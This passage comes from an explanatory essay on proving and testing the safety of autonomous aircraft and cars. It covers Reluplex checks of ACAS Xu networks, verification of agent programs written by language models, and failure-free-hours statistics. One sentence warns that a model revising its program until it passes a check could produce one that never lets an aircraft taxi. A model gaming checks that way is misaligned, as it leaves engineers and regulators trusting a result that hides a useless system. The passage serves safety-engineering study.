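For some small networks, researchers can prove that a property holds for every possible input. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

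In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a tool called Reluplex. One of their properties resembles the head-on rule:

```
intruder_ahead ∧ intruder_approaching ⇒ advice ≠ clear_of_conflict
```

The property covers every distance, angle and speed within stated ranges, so no tool can try the cases one at a time. The tool instead uses the fact that each of these neurons either outputs zero ("off") or passes on its input unchanged ("on"). Once the tool has fixed which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but within a limited range of inputs many neurons can be in only one state, so the tool can rule out most patterns without trying them.

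These checks often took hours in 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that tools now finish many of the same checks in seconds. For one typical property, six tools took between 2 and 43 seconds to prove that no input violates it.

Driving networks are far bigger than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The planner that Smirnova and colleagues trained has 37 million, and Dagda and colleagues' driving network has two billion. Verification tools can handle some large image networks, but usually only for a much narrower property, such as that slight changes to one picture don't change the network's answer.

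Writing the property to be proved is a harder problem, and faster tools would not solve it. The ACAS Xu formula works because distance and angle are inputs to the network. A learned driver that takes camera images has no input for "pedestrian", and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain one. Engineers could have a second network recognise pedestrians, but then the proof would depend on that network being right.

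A proof about one piece of advice also doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. Whether they do depends on a series of recommendations, how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other pilot does. To prove separation, researchers would need an explicit model of both aircraft, as they did for the Executive's 500-foot property.

### Checking what a language model writes

A language model could also write the agent program before the vehicle enters service. Engineers would then check the program and leave the language model out of the vehicle. This keeps almost all of the original method, because AJPF works the same way whether the plans come from a person or a model. If AJPF found a violation, the engineers could give the model the counterexample and ask for a correction. They could also wait two hours for each check, which would be impossible if the model wrote new plans in flight.

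The best figures for road vehicles are for rules rather than whole programs. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for safety rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule makes Apollo keep longer distances whenever another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. With hand-written rules, Apollo complied in all the law-breaking scenes the researchers tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they worked in five scenes out of eight. The failures show why someone has to check the rules a model writes, but eight scenes are very few and o1 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

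The properties to be checked need to come from a different source than the program. If one model writes both the program and the formulas, both may contain the same misreading of the Highway Code, and the program will still pass the check. A person with legal knowledge should approve the formulas. The formulas also have to require the vehicle to make progress. Otherwise, a model that keeps revising its program until it passes could produce one that never lets an aircraft taxi.

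Work on aircraft is less developed. *AeroEval* (2026) proposes validating AI-generated drone missions in stages, covering both the program and its execution. This is close to the approach here, but a drone can carry out its mission exactly and still break a rule of the air. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of drones that make their own decisions, describes their certification procedures as underdeveloped. It notes that existing procedures cover mechanical reliability, operator training and the radio link, none of which shows whether the software makes good decisions.

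### Three billion hours without a failure

Regulators could count a system's failures without examining how it works. This method applies equally to trained networks and hand-written programs, but it needs a great deal of data.

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of N hours without a failure is (1 − p)^N. If that chance is below 5%, a failure-free record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting the two equal gives:

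```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05   so, for small p,   p ≈ 3/N
```

After N hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N per hour. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N. The table applies the formula to the aviation limits that Patchett and colleagues list.

| Worst permitted failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
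|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours (minor) | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (major) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (hazardous) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342 years |

Counting is therefore practical for the milder failures but hopeless for catastrophic ones. Cars are an intermediate case. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe by that measure. At Waymo's 2025 rate of two million miles a week, that would take nearly three years. Strictly, all those miles should be driven with the same version of the software, but the version that caused the school-bus fault was in use for only about three months.

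The formula also shows how little some of the experiments can establish. Lin and colleagues completed 30 runs without a crash. If the runs were independent, that would limit the crash rate only to about 10% per run, but the runs used the same ten starting positions three times each. Their formal argument that a safe fallback always exists is stronger evidence. If each of Dagda and colleagues' 3,600 test images had been an independent test of giving way, a perfect score would still allow a failure rate of up to one in 1,200.

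A simulator could supply billions of hours, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy. Fisher argued in his talk that every probabilistic model of the real world is wrong, that nobody knows how wrong, and that small errors can have huge effects when a system relies on deep reinforcement learning. Even the first model of the Executive's simple head-on encounter was off by 309 feet.

A proof doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either. It covers more cases than any fleet could fly, but only if its assumptions are true. If there is even a 1% chance that an important assumption is false, the proof alone can't justify near-certainty about the aircraft. It is useful because it rules out one kind of failure, the wrong decision on correct information, which would take centuries of flying to rule out by counting failures.

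### The case for judging the whole vehicle

Critics of hand-written decision layers argue that skilled driving involves much more than anyone can write down. Smirnova and colleagues say that reliance on handcrafted logic limits how well a planner copes with complex or unfamiliar situations. A program can also follow every rule in the Highway Code and still drive unacceptably. For example, Rule 113 allows drivers to leave their headlights off at night on a lit street, but Collenette and colleagues point out that other road users would find a car without lights alarming.

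Good drivers also break formal rules. The 2026 study of rulebook-aware control scores driving against 25 formal rules, some of which flag even recorded expert driving at high rates. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of one of their tests because so many of the human drivers in their data broke them. People probably drive worse than they should, and the formulas are probably also stricter than the law as people understand it. In either case, a car that satisfied every formula would not fit easily into ordinary traffic.

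On this view, regulators should judge the complete vehicle by what it does. Fisher, who favours checked agents, accepts that practical tests of a whole system often give users and regulators more confidence than proofs do. These tests cover the cameras, the brakes and the interactions between them, which the proofs leave out. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence of this kind, and nobody has produced comparable evidence for a car controlled by a BDI agent.

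The usual measures of a whole vehicle's performance are a poor guide to whether it obeys particular rules. Of Smirnova and colleagues' standard planners, the one that reached its destination most often, in 74% of tests, had the worst score for arriving while obeying the sign, at 2.9%. Collision rates were a better guide overall, but they were almost no help in predicting whether a planner would take a forbidden road.

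Testers can fix this by scoring whole-vehicle tests with the formulas and counting encounters instead of hours. A rule about zebra crossings applies for only a few seconds in a long drive, so millions of ordinary miles may contain few difficult cases. If testers stage 3,000 independent and varied crossings and find no violations with the formula, they can say with 95% confidence that the car fails to give way at no more than about one such crossing in 1,000. This works for a neural network even if they don't know how it decides, provided the staged crossings resemble those the car will meet on the road.
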